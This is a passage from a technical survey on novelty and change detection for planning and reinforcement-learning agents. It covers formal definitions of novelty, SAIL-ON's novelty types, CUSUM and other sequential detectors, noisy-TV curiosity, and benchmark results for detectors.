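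These models can also represent how searching one room changes the chances for the others. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone has already left the building, and that otherwise each of the five rooms has a 0.4 chance of containing somebody. The chance for any single room is still 0.2. But if the first room is empty, the chance for the next falls to 0.15, then to about 0.11 after two empty rooms and 0.07 after three. If the robot finds somebody, the chance for every remaining room rises to 0.4. Working backwards from the last room shows that the best policy is to give up if the first three rooms are empty, whereas the planner with the imaginary casualties would search all five.

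Planning with a full POMDP takes a lot of computation because it has to assign probabilities over every combination of facts. One relation among ten objects, such as which object is inside which, already allows 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. *Model-Based Relational RL When Object Existence is Partially Observable* (Vien and Toussaint, 2014) uses an approximation that takes less computation. Alongside each fact, the agent records whether it knows that fact, including whether a possible object exists. It then learns rules from experience, such as "opening a closed box reveals a block", with a probability for each outcome. The agent can therefore estimate a number like 0.2 itself, which the other methods leave to the designer, but only if it has opened many similar boxes.

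### Searching for what the plan left out

Work from 2026 has moved to household tasks, and several of the newer systems use language models to make guesses about missing objects. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot that can't reach its goal with the partial model it starts with. The system forms hypotheses about what is missing, such as where an unlisted object might be, and makes plans that both advance the task and test the hypotheses they rely on. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, confirms or rejects each hypothesis, and the robot updates its model and plans again.

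This search begins only when the goal is unreachable. "Fetch a mug" triggers it if the model contains no mug, but "report every injured person" doesn't, because the goal already seems to hold when the model lists nobody. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) deals with a related case, in which every action succeeds but the robot then sees objects that the rest of its plan ignores. In one task, the robot must put groceries in a cupboard and mugs in a container that starts closed. The robot remembers what it has seen, so an object that comes back into view doesn't count as a discovery. It can therefore notice that its plan is incomplete even when no action has failed, but only if it sees the missing object.

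All these methods depend on what the designer has already named. *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization* (2018) defines an open domain as one where the set of objects may be unknown and even infinite, but the agent knows every type of object and every property in advance. This definition excludes objects of unknown types. In the corridor tests, the designers had supplied the terms "human" and "injured", the detector for coloured boxes and the 100 points. They had also told the robot to watch for doorways, because watching for everything would have been impractical. If an injured person had been lying behind a hole in the wall, the robot would not have detected a doorway, so it would not have added a room or imagined a casualty to look for there.

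## Deciding what counts as a novelty

For a planning agent, a novelty is an aspect of the world that violates a stated or unstated assumption in the agent's model. For example, if a robot's model assumes that people can only be behind doorways, a hole in the wall is a novelty even if it was there before the robot arrived. Someone who defines novelty as change would disagree. Designers and evaluators have to decide what counts as a novelty before they build or grade a detector, because otherwise they can't tell which of its alarms are correct.

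### Comparing the world with past experience

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, begin with cases that are hard to classify. A change may be obvious but make no difference to the task, or it may hurt performance without the agent being able to perceive it. A random sensor error may also give the agent a strange reading when the world hasn't changed. They therefore ask separately whether something is new in the world, in the agent's observations, and in the agent's interpretation of those observations.

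A world state *w* is a list of numbers describing the part of the world relevant to the task. The perceptual operator *P* turns it into an observation, *x* = *P*(*w*), which is usually a shorter list. *P* covers the sensors and any processing that happens before the observation reaches the agent. The agent's recognition function *f* takes *x* and the agent's internal state *s*, and returns a new internal state and an action. *N* is the set of internal states that amount to a judgement that the input is novel, and it is empty if the agent never makes that judgement.

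The evaluator needs some further things that the agent doesn't have. One is *E*, a record of every world state the agent has been through, whether or not it remembers them. Another is a dissimilarity function *D*, which measures how much two world states differ for the purposes of the task, with a threshold *δ* above which the difference counts. There is one *D* for the world and one for observations. For a new world state *w′*, the definitions are then:

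```
world novelty:        min D_world(w, w′) > δ_world    over all w in E
observation novelty:  min D_obs(w, w′)   > δ_obs      over all w in E
agent novelty:        f(P(w′), s) puts the agent in a state in N
```

The minimum means that *w′* must differ enough from everything in the record, including whatever it most resembles.

The sixteen-step plan for the pogo stick shows how much depends on *D* and *δ*. Suppose the dissimilarity *D* counts the steps in the plan that would turn out differently in the two worlds. If the trees have moved, every step still has the same result, so *D* is 0 and the new layout is not a novelty. If breaking a tree now yields two logs, *D* is 1, so the change is a novelty when the threshold *δ* is 0 but not when it is 1. If planting a sapling now uses up a diamond, *D* is 0 again, because the plan plants no saplings. Boult and colleagues use a similar measure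 for CartPole, a simulation in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. They compare the results of taking the same action from the same observed state in the old and new worlds.

Only an oracle, someone with access to *E* and *D*, can say whether a world state is truly novel. The agent can only supply its own judgement, which may disagree with the oracle's in either direction. Several combinations have names:

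- Unanimous novelty is new in the world, looks new, and the agent recognizes it as new. The supplier walks into the field, and the agent puts it in the category "unknown".
- Faux novelty is new only to the observations or the agent. A transmission glitch garbles the picture of a scene that hasn't changed.
- Ignored novelty is new in the world or in the observations, but the agent doesn't register it. The agent sees the supplier and takes it for an ordinary trader.

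There is also a name, imperceptible novelty, for changes in the world that make no difference to the observations.

What counts as faux novelty depends on whether the evaluator treats the sensors as part of the world. In the version above, *P* can change over time without any change in *w*, so a failing camera produces faux novelty. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, gives another version that includes the condition of the hardware in the world state. A failing camera can then be a genuine world novelty, which seems right for a robot that has to keep operating with that camera.

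In the CartPole tests, a large dissimilarity did not always mean worse performance, so the framework also needs regret. This is the loss from the action the agent took minus the loss from the best action. World regret takes the best action for someone who knows the full world state, and observation regret takes the best action for someone who has only the agent's observations. Two more names depend on regret:

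- Managed novelty has almost no effect on regret. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021), in *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty*, give the example of a page in a new language but a familiar alphabet, which a transcription program can still copy letter by letter.
- Nuisance novelty makes the two regrets disagree. Suppose that an invisible pendulum swings above the cart and sometimes hits the pole. Someone who could see it would steer clear, so world regret is high. Nobody with the agent's view could have done better, so observation regret is low.

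Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid nuisance novelties or allow for them in the scoring, because otherwise an agent loses points for something it could not have known.

All this gives the evaluator a standard but doesn't help the agent reach its own judgement. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) replaces the separate spaces with one general definition, in which an event is novel if it falls outside the set of known events. The paper extends this to a learner with a set of hypotheses about what is producing its observations. The learner can reject a hypothesis when the observations are far from typical of what it would produce. If the learner rejects every hypothesis, it has grounds to conclude that the true one is missing. The agent at the locked table could have done this after its ten failures in a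 row, and would have learned that its list was incomplete, though not that the table was locked.

### What the agent cannot derive

Goel and colleagues define novelty by what the agent knows, not by what has happened to it. A mass spectrometer may be a novelty to a patient and routine to the doctor who uses it. Let *K* be the agent's knowledge, including its facts and rules and whatever its neural networks have learned. A representation *ν* of some aspect of the world is a novelty for that agent if

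K ⊬ ν

which means that the agent can't derive *ν* from *K*.

The two definitions can give different results. If a designer describes the supplier fully in the agent's model, the first supplier the agent meets is still a world novelty for Boult and colleagues, because nothing like it is in the record, but it is not a novelty for Goel and colleagues. The faulty operator for planting saplings gives the opposite result. If an agent had planted fifty saplings without revising the operator, its record would contain the true effect fifty times, so the next planting would not be a world novelty. It would still be a novelty under the second definition, because the agent couldn't derive that effect. The second definition seems better for finding out whether an agent's model is incomplete.

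This definition is also very broad. The agent can't derive the position of a tree it hasn't seen, so every new arrangement of trees counts as a novelty, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore sort novelties by their effect on the task.

| Type | Definition | In the pogo-stick world |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Every plan the agent can derive fails, but it could derive a working one if it knew of the novelty | No tree can be broken, and logs come from the traders |
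| Obstructive | The novelty makes an executor fail | A fence stops the agent from walking up to a tree |
| Beneficial | Knowing of the novelty would give the agent a shorter plan than any it has | A chest contains every ingredient |
| Nuisance | Knowing of the novelty would not give the agent a shorter plan, and its existing plans still work | The supplier deals only in goods that pogo sticks don't need |

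These types can overlap. If every tree has a fence and the agent could break through one, the fences are both obstructive and prohibitive, because no plan works until the agent accounts for them. An obstructive novelty may do no harm if the agent's plan doesn't use the executor that fails. A change that makes the task impossible, such as the removal of every diamond, doesn't fit any of the types well, because a prohibitive novelty has to leave some plan that would work.

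The chest is a beneficial novelty by this definition, although *NovelGym* didn't count it as one for agents that start from a plan. An agent that knew what was in the chest could walk to it and unpack it instead of carrying out the first fourteen of its sixteen steps.

The word "nuisance" has different meanings in these papers. Goel and colleagues call the irrelevant supplier a nuisance because the agent can ignore it without harm. Boult and colleagues apply the word to the invisible pendulum, even though it may knock the pole over every time. Their term "managed novelty" is closer to what Goel and colleagues mean by nuisance.

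### SAIL-ON's eight types

A novelty type that depends on what one agent knows is hard to use for comparing agents, and SAIL-ON had ten teams designing agents. The program therefore sorted novelties by which part of the world changed. An early presentation listed nine types, and after several revisions the program settled on the eight below. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with changes to chess.

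| Type | What is new | Example from chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Other actors | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | Other actors' behaviour | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between several things or actors | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things or actors | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's own |
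| Environment | Features that don't belong to any one thing or actor | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | Other actors' objectives | To win, a player must capture one of each type of piece |
| Events | Changes of state that no actor directly causes | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

The program called this a hierarchy, but the order does not imply that one type contains another. The boundaries between types are also unclear. The goals type concerns other actors' objectives, yet the chess example changes what the agent itself must do to win. A wider board could also be classed as a change to the environment.

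Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) report in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* that the groups generating novelties for SAIL-ON applied the definitions differently. Molineaux et al. wanted tests that a computer could carry out, which required a formal description of the change to the environment.

They describe an environment in two parts. The domain sets out how the world works, with its types of object, its actions, and the events and processes that happen without anyone choosing them. The scenario generator draws the starting objects and their properties from probability distributions, and it includes a formula for scoring each agent. A novelty is then a sequence of edits to this description. R-transformations edit the domain, and there are thirty of them, such as adding an action or removing a precondition. T-transformations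 edit the scenario generator. In plainer notation than theirs, these edits would lock the crafting table:

```
R:  add a property        locked(table)
R:  add a precondition    CRAFT POGO STICK needs locked(table) = false
T:  set the start         locked(table) = true for every table
```

Each of the eight types has a logical test that takes the list of edits and returns true or false. The test for goals only checks whether the scoring formula has been replaced. The test for objects accepts, among other things, a new object property that affects what can happen in the domain. The lock passes this test because crafting now depends on the property.

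These definitions treat a novelty as a difference between two environments, without reference to any agent, so it exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. Molineaux and colleagues argue that this makes comparisons between agents fair. If novelty depended on experience, two agents would face the same novelty only if their experiences had been identical.

The drawback is that a novelty's type depends on how somebody wrote the domain. Suppose the experimenter makes the lock a separate object and adds a relation, secures(lock, table), on which crafting depends. The edits now pass the test for relations and still pass the test for objects, although the program intended the types to be mutually exclusive. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that design choices have moved novelties from one type to another, and that an agent with a learned description of its world might classify a change differently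 from a human observer. Their language also can't express what an agent can observe, so it can't describe a robot losing its GPS signal.

### Whether a list of changes can be open

The idea of describing novelty as edits to an environment comes from an earlier paper, Langley's (2019) *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*. He considers an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that enters a region with strong currents, unfamiliar kelp and volcanic vents. He describes such environments by their space and time, the structures in them, the processes that change those structures, and the constraints on what can happen. A transformation alters one of these. For example, it could make the water's viscosity vary from place to place, introduce a new species, add hailstorms, or change the rules of a race. Langley also includes changes to perception, such as a new blind spot, which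 the later formal language leaves out.

Boult and colleagues argue that any generative theory of novelty must be incomplete, because once someone has defined the worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them, the whole collection is itself a closed world. Their own theory is only for judging whether a given input is novel, not for producing novel inputs. They compare it to defining a shape by an equation, which lets us check whether a point lies on the shape even if nobody has a procedure for drawing it. They accept that a generative theory can be consistent with theirs but don't require one.

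The objection is logically correct. The formal language can generate infinitely many environments, but none of them includes the lost GPS signal. However, this collection is closed only for the person who wrote the language. An agent whose designers never saw the collection still faces changes that its model leaves out, and this may be enough for a test.

Transformations also let an experimenter produce and control novelties, which a criterion alone doesn't. The experimenter can give ten agents the same locked table, repeat the trial a hundred times, and then lock only half the tables. Langley wanted to vary the type of change, how often changes occur and how many occur at once. One of his hypotheses was that global changes would harm performance more than local ones, but that agents would recover from them faster because they would encounter evidence of them everywhere. Testing this requires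 generating matched sets of global and local changes.

A person who picks the transformations may favour the kinds that people tend to think of. Dannenhauer, Molineaux and colleagues therefore call human-designed novelties biased, and doubt that coping with them shows that an agent can cope with the truly unforeseen. They built a program that generates transformations at random, so no person chooses the examples, but the program can still produce only what its language can express.

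When nobody designed the change, a criterion is more useful than a list of transformations. An experimenter who has a dissimilarity function and the records of a vehicle that failed at sea can ask whether the conditions were new to that vehicle, whether its sensors registered the difference, and whether a better decision was possible. The experimenter couldn't answer any of these questions with a list of transformations. But each field needs a new function, and Prijatelj and colleagues conclude from this that no universal theory of novelty is possible.

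The criterion also has some of the incompleteness that Boult and colleagues find in generative theories. Someone has to choose which numbers describe a world state before *D* can compare two states. In their CartPole example, these numbers include gravity, the length of the pole and the force of a push, but not the temperature. The dissimilarity between two worlds that differed only in temperature would therefore be zero, even if the cold in one of them made the bearings seize up.

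## Telling real change from noise and bad luck

Suppose the agent at the crafting table has always failed about one time in twenty, and today it fails four times in ten. Somebody may have damaged the table, or the agent may have been unlucky. The agent can only judge from its own observations, so its designer has to choose which ones it will track.

### What to monitor

The input is the easiest thing to monitor. The agent keeps a record of normal readings and raises an alarm when a new one is far outside that range, as when a supplier walks into a field that never had one. But this check misses any change that leaves every reading looking ordinary. For example, a locked table looks like an open one, and if a camera's pictures arrive a second late, each still shows a familiar scene.

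The agent can also compare what it predicted with what happened next. This catches the lock, because the predicted pogo stick doesn't appear. Mohan and colleagues' agent, HYDRA, checks its planning model this way. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to robots with a world model, a neural network trained to predict observations and rewards. Once fully trained, the world model's errors stay nearly constant in familiar conditions, so a simple threshold on them was enough to flag a change. However, an agent can only check predictions about actions it takes, and many of the errors it finds don't affect its task.

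The last option is to monitor task performance. In *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical puzzles based on the game Angry Birds, agents track their pass rate over the last five or ten attempts and raise an alarm when it moves too many standard deviations from normal. This method ignores harmless changes, but it can be slow. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) points out that rewards may be rare, and that once they fall it may be too late to recover. Monitoring performance also never reveals an unopened chest of ingredients, because the chest doesn't make performance worse.

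Some changes don't show up in any of these signals. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) gives the example of an altered object that looks normal and that the agent can't reach.

Boult and colleagues found that a CartPole agent's predictions can get worse without hurting its performance. The agent simulates a push to the left and a push to the right, then picks whichever leaves the pole closer to upright. They gave it wrong values for the physics and didn't let it learn. Wrong values for gravity or the force of a push made its predictions worse, but over a wide range it balanced the pole as well as before, presumably because the simulation still ranked the two pushes correctly. It failed only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or strong enough to tip the pole out of bounds at once. A sideways force on the cart harmed both predictions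 and performance because it changes which push is better.

An alarm based on prediction error would therefore go off when gravity changes, while one based on performance often wouldn't. The alarm is a distraction while the agent is balancing the pole, but the agent needs to know about the change if its next task is to throw something.

### Four failures in ten

If crafting still fails 5 per cent of the time, the chance of four or more failures in ten attempts is about 0.1 per cent. This is different from the chance that the table hasn't changed. To calculate that, the agent also needs to know how common changes are and how often crafting would fail if the table had changed.

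Suppose that one table in a thousand has changed, and that a changed table fails half the time. Then the calculation is:

```
chance of exactly 4 failures, old table:      210 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁶  ≈ 0.00096
chance of exactly 4 failures, changed table:  210 × 0.5¹⁰          ≈ 0.205
odds of a change:  (1 / 999) × (0.205 / 0.00096)                   ≈ 0.21
```

Odds of 0.21 to 1 are a probability of about 18 per cent. In a million tables with ten attempts at each, about 205 of the 1,000 changed tables would produce exactly four failures, and so would about 964 of the 999,000 unchanged ones. Most tables with four failures would therefore be unchanged ones where the attempts failed by chance.

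With five failures the probability rises to about 80 per cent. A failure is ten times as likely at a changed table as at an unchanged one, and a success about half as likely, so replacing one success with a failure multiplies the odds that the table has changed by 19. The probability also depends on the base rate, the share of tables that have changed, as the table below shows.

| Failures in ten | 1 in 100 changed | 1 in 1,000 changed | 1 in 10,000 changed |
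|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 18% | 2% |
| 5 | 98% | 80% | 29% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99% | 88% |

An agent in an open world rarely has a good estimate of the base rate, and it also has to assume how often a changed table would fail. If the designer assumed a changed table fails only 20 per cent of the time, the four failures put the probability of a change at 8 per cent. If the designer considered only locks, the six successes rule out a change, because a locked table never works. The agent can divide its probability among several failure rates, but it needs at least one to do the calculation.

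### Adding up the evidence

An agent that checks every batch of ten attempts will see four or more failures about once in a thousand batches even if nothing changes, so it needs a rule for continuous monitoring, which statisticians call sequential or quickest change detection.

An early relative is Abraham Wald's sequential test, which compares two fixed hypotheses. After each observation, it updates the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other, and it stops when the ratio gets high or low enough. This works badly for a table that breaks after years of service, because the long run of successes counts as evidence that the table is sound, and new failures would have to outweigh all of it. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change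 Detection*, give the rule, which with logarithms to base 10 is

W ← max(0, W + log₁₀(probability if changed / probability if not))

For the crafting table, a failure adds 1 and a success subtracts 0.28. With an alarm threshold of 3, a run of ten attempts with four failures could go like this:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | works | works | fails | works | fails | fails | works | fails |
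| W | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 2.72 | 2.44 | 3.44 |

The alarm goes off at the eighth attempt. A threshold of 3 is meant to keep false alarms to an average of one per thousand attempts, but that doesn't mean 99.9 per cent of alarms are real. If false alarms came that often and real changes only once in ten thousand attempts, most alarms would be false.

Raising CUSUM's threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a noisy signal whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2 in their units, CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but it also raises a false alarm at observation 112. A delay of 60 observations lasts two months if the sensor takes daily readings, or one second if it takes 60 readings per second.

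The average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average amount that *W* gains per observation after the change. For the crafting table the gain is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.36, so the delay is about eight attempts. Raising the threshold to 6 lowers the target for false alarms to one in a million and increases the delay to only about 17 attempts, which seems worthwhile. Small changes take much longer to detect. If the failure rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent, a CUSUM designed for exactly that change gains only 0.009 per attempt, so the delay is more than 300 attempts even with a threshold of 3.

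When the designer knows the distributions before and after the change, a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. An agent facing an unforeseen change doesn't know the distribution after it. If its scores are based on a 50 per cent failure rate after the change and the true rate becomes 10 per cent, *W* falls by 0.15 per attempt on average, so only a chance run of failures will set off the alarm.

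The detectors in Saha and Ramdas (2026), *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, don't require the designer to specify the distribution before or after the change. They cover every possible time of change and every candidate for an unchanging distribution, and accumulate evidence against even the best-fitting candidate. They can detect changes in the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, which is close to what a planning agent needs. The designer still has to choose the general class of distributions.

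*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) also derives a limit that applies to every method, assuming independent observations and strict control of false alarms. For each change the detector is meant to catch, some event defined on a finite number of observations must be more probable after the change than under any distribution that counts as normal. A countable list of such events must cover all the changes. "At least four failures in ten" meets the condition for the crafting table, since its probability rises from 0.1 per cent to 83 per cent. But if the designer counts every failure rate up to 50 per cent as normal, no event meets the condition.

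### The noisy TV

So far the agent has known how random its world normally is. Without that knowledge, it can easily mistake randomness for something worth investigating. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on curious agents, which earned a reward whenever their predictions were wrong so that they would explore what they didn't yet understand. Such an agent may stay in front of a television showing random pictures, because its predictions will keep being wrong and it will keep earning rewards.

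*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes this to confusing two sources of error. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks as it collects informative data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensors and remains however much data the agent collects. A detector that treats every surprise as a sign of change makes the same mistake as the curious agent.

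The surprise of an outcome, in bits, is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave it. If the television picks one of 16 channels at random, every picture carries 4 bits of surprise. The crafting table normally averages 0.29 bits per attempt, but 1.8 when four attempts in ten fail. The television is still more surprising than the table, even though only the table may have changed. To look for change, an agent should therefore subtract the average surprise its model predicts, which leaves zero for the television and about 1.5 bits for the table.

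This comparison assumes that the model already has the right probabilities for the television. An agent that has just found one can't tell whether the pictures are random or follow a pattern it hasn't learned. Schmidhuber's first remedy was to reward only errors that shrink over time, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* also monitors learning progress. Applied to the table, this separates a learnable change from chance. If the failure rate has risen to 50 per cent, the agent's predictions improve as it learns the new rate, but it still can't predict which attempts will fail.

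Another remedy is to ignore whatever the agent's actions don't affect. That works for a television the agent can't control, but it fails if the agent holds the remote, because pressing the button causes an unpredictable change.

Designers also estimate ignorance by training several models on different samples of the same data and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Disagreement tends to be high in unfamiliar states. But the models never learned about the lock, so they can all predict that crafting will work at a locked table.

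### How well detectors work

Zollicoffer and colleagues wanted a detector without a threshold to tune, since choosing one requires some idea of the novelties to come. Their agents use DreamerV2, a world model that keeps a compressed estimate of the current state. The detector compares the full estimate, based on the agent's history and the current image, with versions that leave something out. It treats the situation as normal as long as

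distance(history only) + distance(image only) ≤ distance(neither)

where each distance is the divergence of that version from the full estimate. In a familiar world, the history predicts the image well and the left side stays small. When the world changes, the history misleads, and the left side can exceed the right.

The researchers trained agents in a grid world, four Atari games and four simulated control tasks, then altered each environment and recorded 300 episodes without retraining. The new detector's false-alarm rate was at most 1 per cent in every unaltered environment. RIQN, an older method that applies CUSUM to prediction errors, had false-alarm rates of 17 to 43 per cent in the Atari games. When the cars in the game Freeway turned invisible, the new detector reacted at once. In a one-armed version of Boxing, it took 53 steps to react, while RIQN took 348.

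RIQN was sometimes faster than the new detector, but its fast alarms were not always reliable. In a three-dimensional CartPole with altered damping, it raised the alarm within two to five steps, while the new detector took 20 to 25. But RIQN's false-alarm rate there reached 68 per cent, and its AUC was only 0.52 to 0.54. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reading from after the change scores higher than one from normal conditions, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new detector also did little better than chance on a four-legged robot with altered damping, where its AUC was 0.51.

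In one false alarm, the detector flagged the other side of a door as a novelty because the agent had always walked through from left to right and had never seen it. In a test where the real change was a goal that no longer worked, such false alarms kept accuracy at 0.49. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised accuracy to 0.91. Zollicoffer and colleagues call the alarm technically correct, and it is if the aim is to find gaps in the agent's model, but it isn't evidence that the world has changed.

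Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) focused on the alarm threshold in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*. In their version of CartPole, balls fly around the cart, and the detector tracks 64 measures of positions, speeds and prediction errors. For each measure, they took the 100 most extreme values from 3,000 normal runs and fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extremes. A bell curve fitted to all the data can describe typical values well but misjudge the rare ones, which set off alarms.

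One team designed the changes, and another built the detector without seeing them. Over 360 runs, the detector found every change to the balls themselves, after about four episodes on average, and every change to how they moved, after about nine. It raised no false alarms. A version that used bell curves found only 72 per cent of the first kind of change and 77 per cent of the second. In all the other runs, it raised a false alarm before the change happened.

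Both versions missed almost all changes to relations and to interactions between balls. The Weibull detector found 3 per cent of the relation changes and 1 per cent of the interaction changes. Boult and colleagues stress that these changes did not hurt the agent's performance, so missing them is excusable for an agent that only balances poles. They say both versions probably missed the interaction changes because the team had pooled the data for all the balls, which would hide any pattern between one ball and another.

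More elaborate measures don't always help. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses just two statistics for each sensor over the last ten steps: the average reading and how closely the latest reading resembles the others. In 23 of 24 tests with noise that carried over from one step to the next, DEEDEE had a higher AUC than PEDM, which learns to predict the effects of actions. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, and PEDM in four minutes. But when severe random noise disturbed the actions of a simulated robot arm, PEDM scored 0.99 and DEEDEE 0.65.

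Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights and tested it on 20 flights per fault. Each fault began a third of the way through, leaving 334 steps in which to detect it. For six of the faults, this is how the detector with the highest AUC did:

| Fault | AUC | Average delay in steps |
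|---|---|---|
| Noise in every reading | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| An engine command that sticks | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements too large | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements that gradually become too large | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings that arrive late | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 (never detected) |

PEDM had the highest AUC for the last four faults and the highest average overall. Its delays were long because its alarm threshold was set to the highest score of any normal flight in a validation set. Its scores often distinguished faulty flights from normal ones well before they exceeded the threshold. A detector based on simple statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower average AUC (0.839 against 0.874), but its average delay was 49 steps instead of 272, so it may be the better choice for an agent that has to act on the alarm.

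CUSUM had an average AUC of 0.495, no better than chance, and was not the best method even for the gradual fault that should have suited it. CUSUM's theoretical guarantee applies when it adds up the right probability ratios, but here it added up deviations from a normal average, so the result doesn't contradict the theory.

Mittag and colleagues also found that a detector can appear to work by responding to the passage of time. One detector, which measures how quickly similar flights diverge, distinguished the later part of a flight from the earlier part with an AUC of 0.81, even though nothing had gone wrong. Its scores tended to rise as a flight went on. They therefore compared each faulty flight with a normal flight at the same time step, and the detector's average AUC over the nine faults was 0.54.

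### Repeating the action

A single failure at the crafting table could mean bad luck or a locked table. If one table in a thousand is locked, the probability that this one is locked is only 2 per cent after one failure, but it rises to 29 per cent after two in a row, 89 per cent after three and 99 per cent after four. Repeated attempts can tell the two apart because only luck varies from one attempt to the next.

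Repeating an action is less informative if failures come in clusters. When the agent's gripper is wet, ten failures in a minute may all have the same cause and be little more evidence than one. Repetition also can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same results. If worn hinges and a faulty gripper would each make crafting fail half the time, the agent can't find out which problem it has by trying again at the same table.

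The agent needs an action for which the two explanations predict different results, such as trying the same materials at a second table. Suppose it makes five attempts at each table in random order, and all five at the first table fail while all five at the second succeed. If the tables were equally good, the chance that all five failures happened at the first table would be 1 in 252, whatever the failure rate. The agent can therefore conclude that the tables probably differ without knowing a base rate or specifying an alternative. The random order stops a gripper that is slowly drying out from making the second table look better.

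An agent with a fixed, finite set of hypotheses can also estimate how long such a test will take. Prijatelj and colleagues proved that it can compute, as precisely as its resources allow, the probability that it will need any given number of further observations. The crafting agent may not be able to make that many observations, since it might have only one table or lose its diamonds each time an attempt fails.

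## Changes the agent has no terms to describe

A detector works on the agent's record of events, and that record contains only what the agent can sense and describe. It follows that some changes are beyond any detector:

1. An agent never compares the world now with the world before. It compares its descriptions of them.
2. If two states of the world have the same description, the agent can't tell them apart.
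3. So if a change alters no description, and no sequence of descriptions, the agent gets no signal of it.

In Goel and colleagues' framework, one state description can correspond to many states of the environment. A hidden change, such as a lock on the crafting table, can leave every description looking ordinary but still alter which descriptions follow which.

Boult and colleagues use the term "imperceptible novelties" for changes in the world that don't show up in the agent's observations. In their example, CartPole has a second cart that the agent can't observe and that never affects the first cart or the pole. If the second cart became twice as heavy, every observation would still lead to the same next observation. The invisible pendulum, by contrast, does affect the observations, because the pole's angle jumps when the pendulum hits it.

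### The wet floor

A change can fail to reach the agent's reasoning for three reasons, and each has a different remedy.

- Sensor limit: the change makes no difference to the readings. A robot whose camera points straight ahead gets the same picture whether or not the floor behind it is wet. It needs another sensor.
- Vocabulary limit: the readings differ, but the agent has no term for the difference. The camera picks up a shiny patch, and the planner receives the description "hall clear" either way. It needs a new predicate.
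- Hypothesis limit: the agent can describe the change but can't consider the right explanation. It records "hall wet" and "cup dropped", but its model allows only the weight of a cup to affect whether it falls. It needs a new rule.

Suppose a robot carries cups through a hall to a living room. It can describe where things are, what it is holding and whether anything blocks the hall, but it has no predicate for wetness. The hall is wet one day in five. The robot slips and drops the cup on 60 per cent of trips when the hall is wet and 2 per cent when it is dry, or 13.6 per cent overall. Its description is the same before each trip, so it can learn the overall rate but not which trips will fail.

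However, the robot can learn something from the order of the failures. If it drops a cup on the first trip of the day, the hall is probably wet, and the chance of a drop on the second trip is 53 per cent, compared with 7 per cent if the first trip succeeds. A robot that tracks this pattern can work out that something missing from its description persists from one trip to the next, even though it has no term for water.

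Now suppose that the robot never slips, but its wheels carry water onto the carpet and ruin it. The description "carpet in living room" stays correct. Each cup arrives as predicted, so the robot has no failures in which to find a pattern. It might detect a problem if somebody later asked it to vacuum and the wet carpet jammed the brush, but the carpet would already be ruined.

### Noticing without a name

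An agent can detect that something is wrong without being able to say what. *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that has to move along a row of cells and turn on a light at the far end. A door blocks the way, and the robot's planner has no model of doors. The robot tries to move right and stays where it is. Because it keeps a list of the effects it expects from each action, it can tell that the move failed, and it sets an indicator that means "stuck". McCarthy's abnormality conditions do much the same in logic.

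The objection holds for the dropped cups, and an agent that can report only that it is stuck is much better off than one that keeps trying to move. But the objection doesn't cover the carpet, where none of the robot's expectations fail.

Even when the indicator works, it doesn't identify what changed, since a door, a jammed wheel and a wet floor can all set it. Li and colleagues have the robot learn a way past the obstacle by trial and error, using the features of the nearest object it can interact with. In their case that object is the door, so it was already in the robot's low-level state and only the planner lacked it. In a wet hall, the nearest such object might have nothing to do with the problem.

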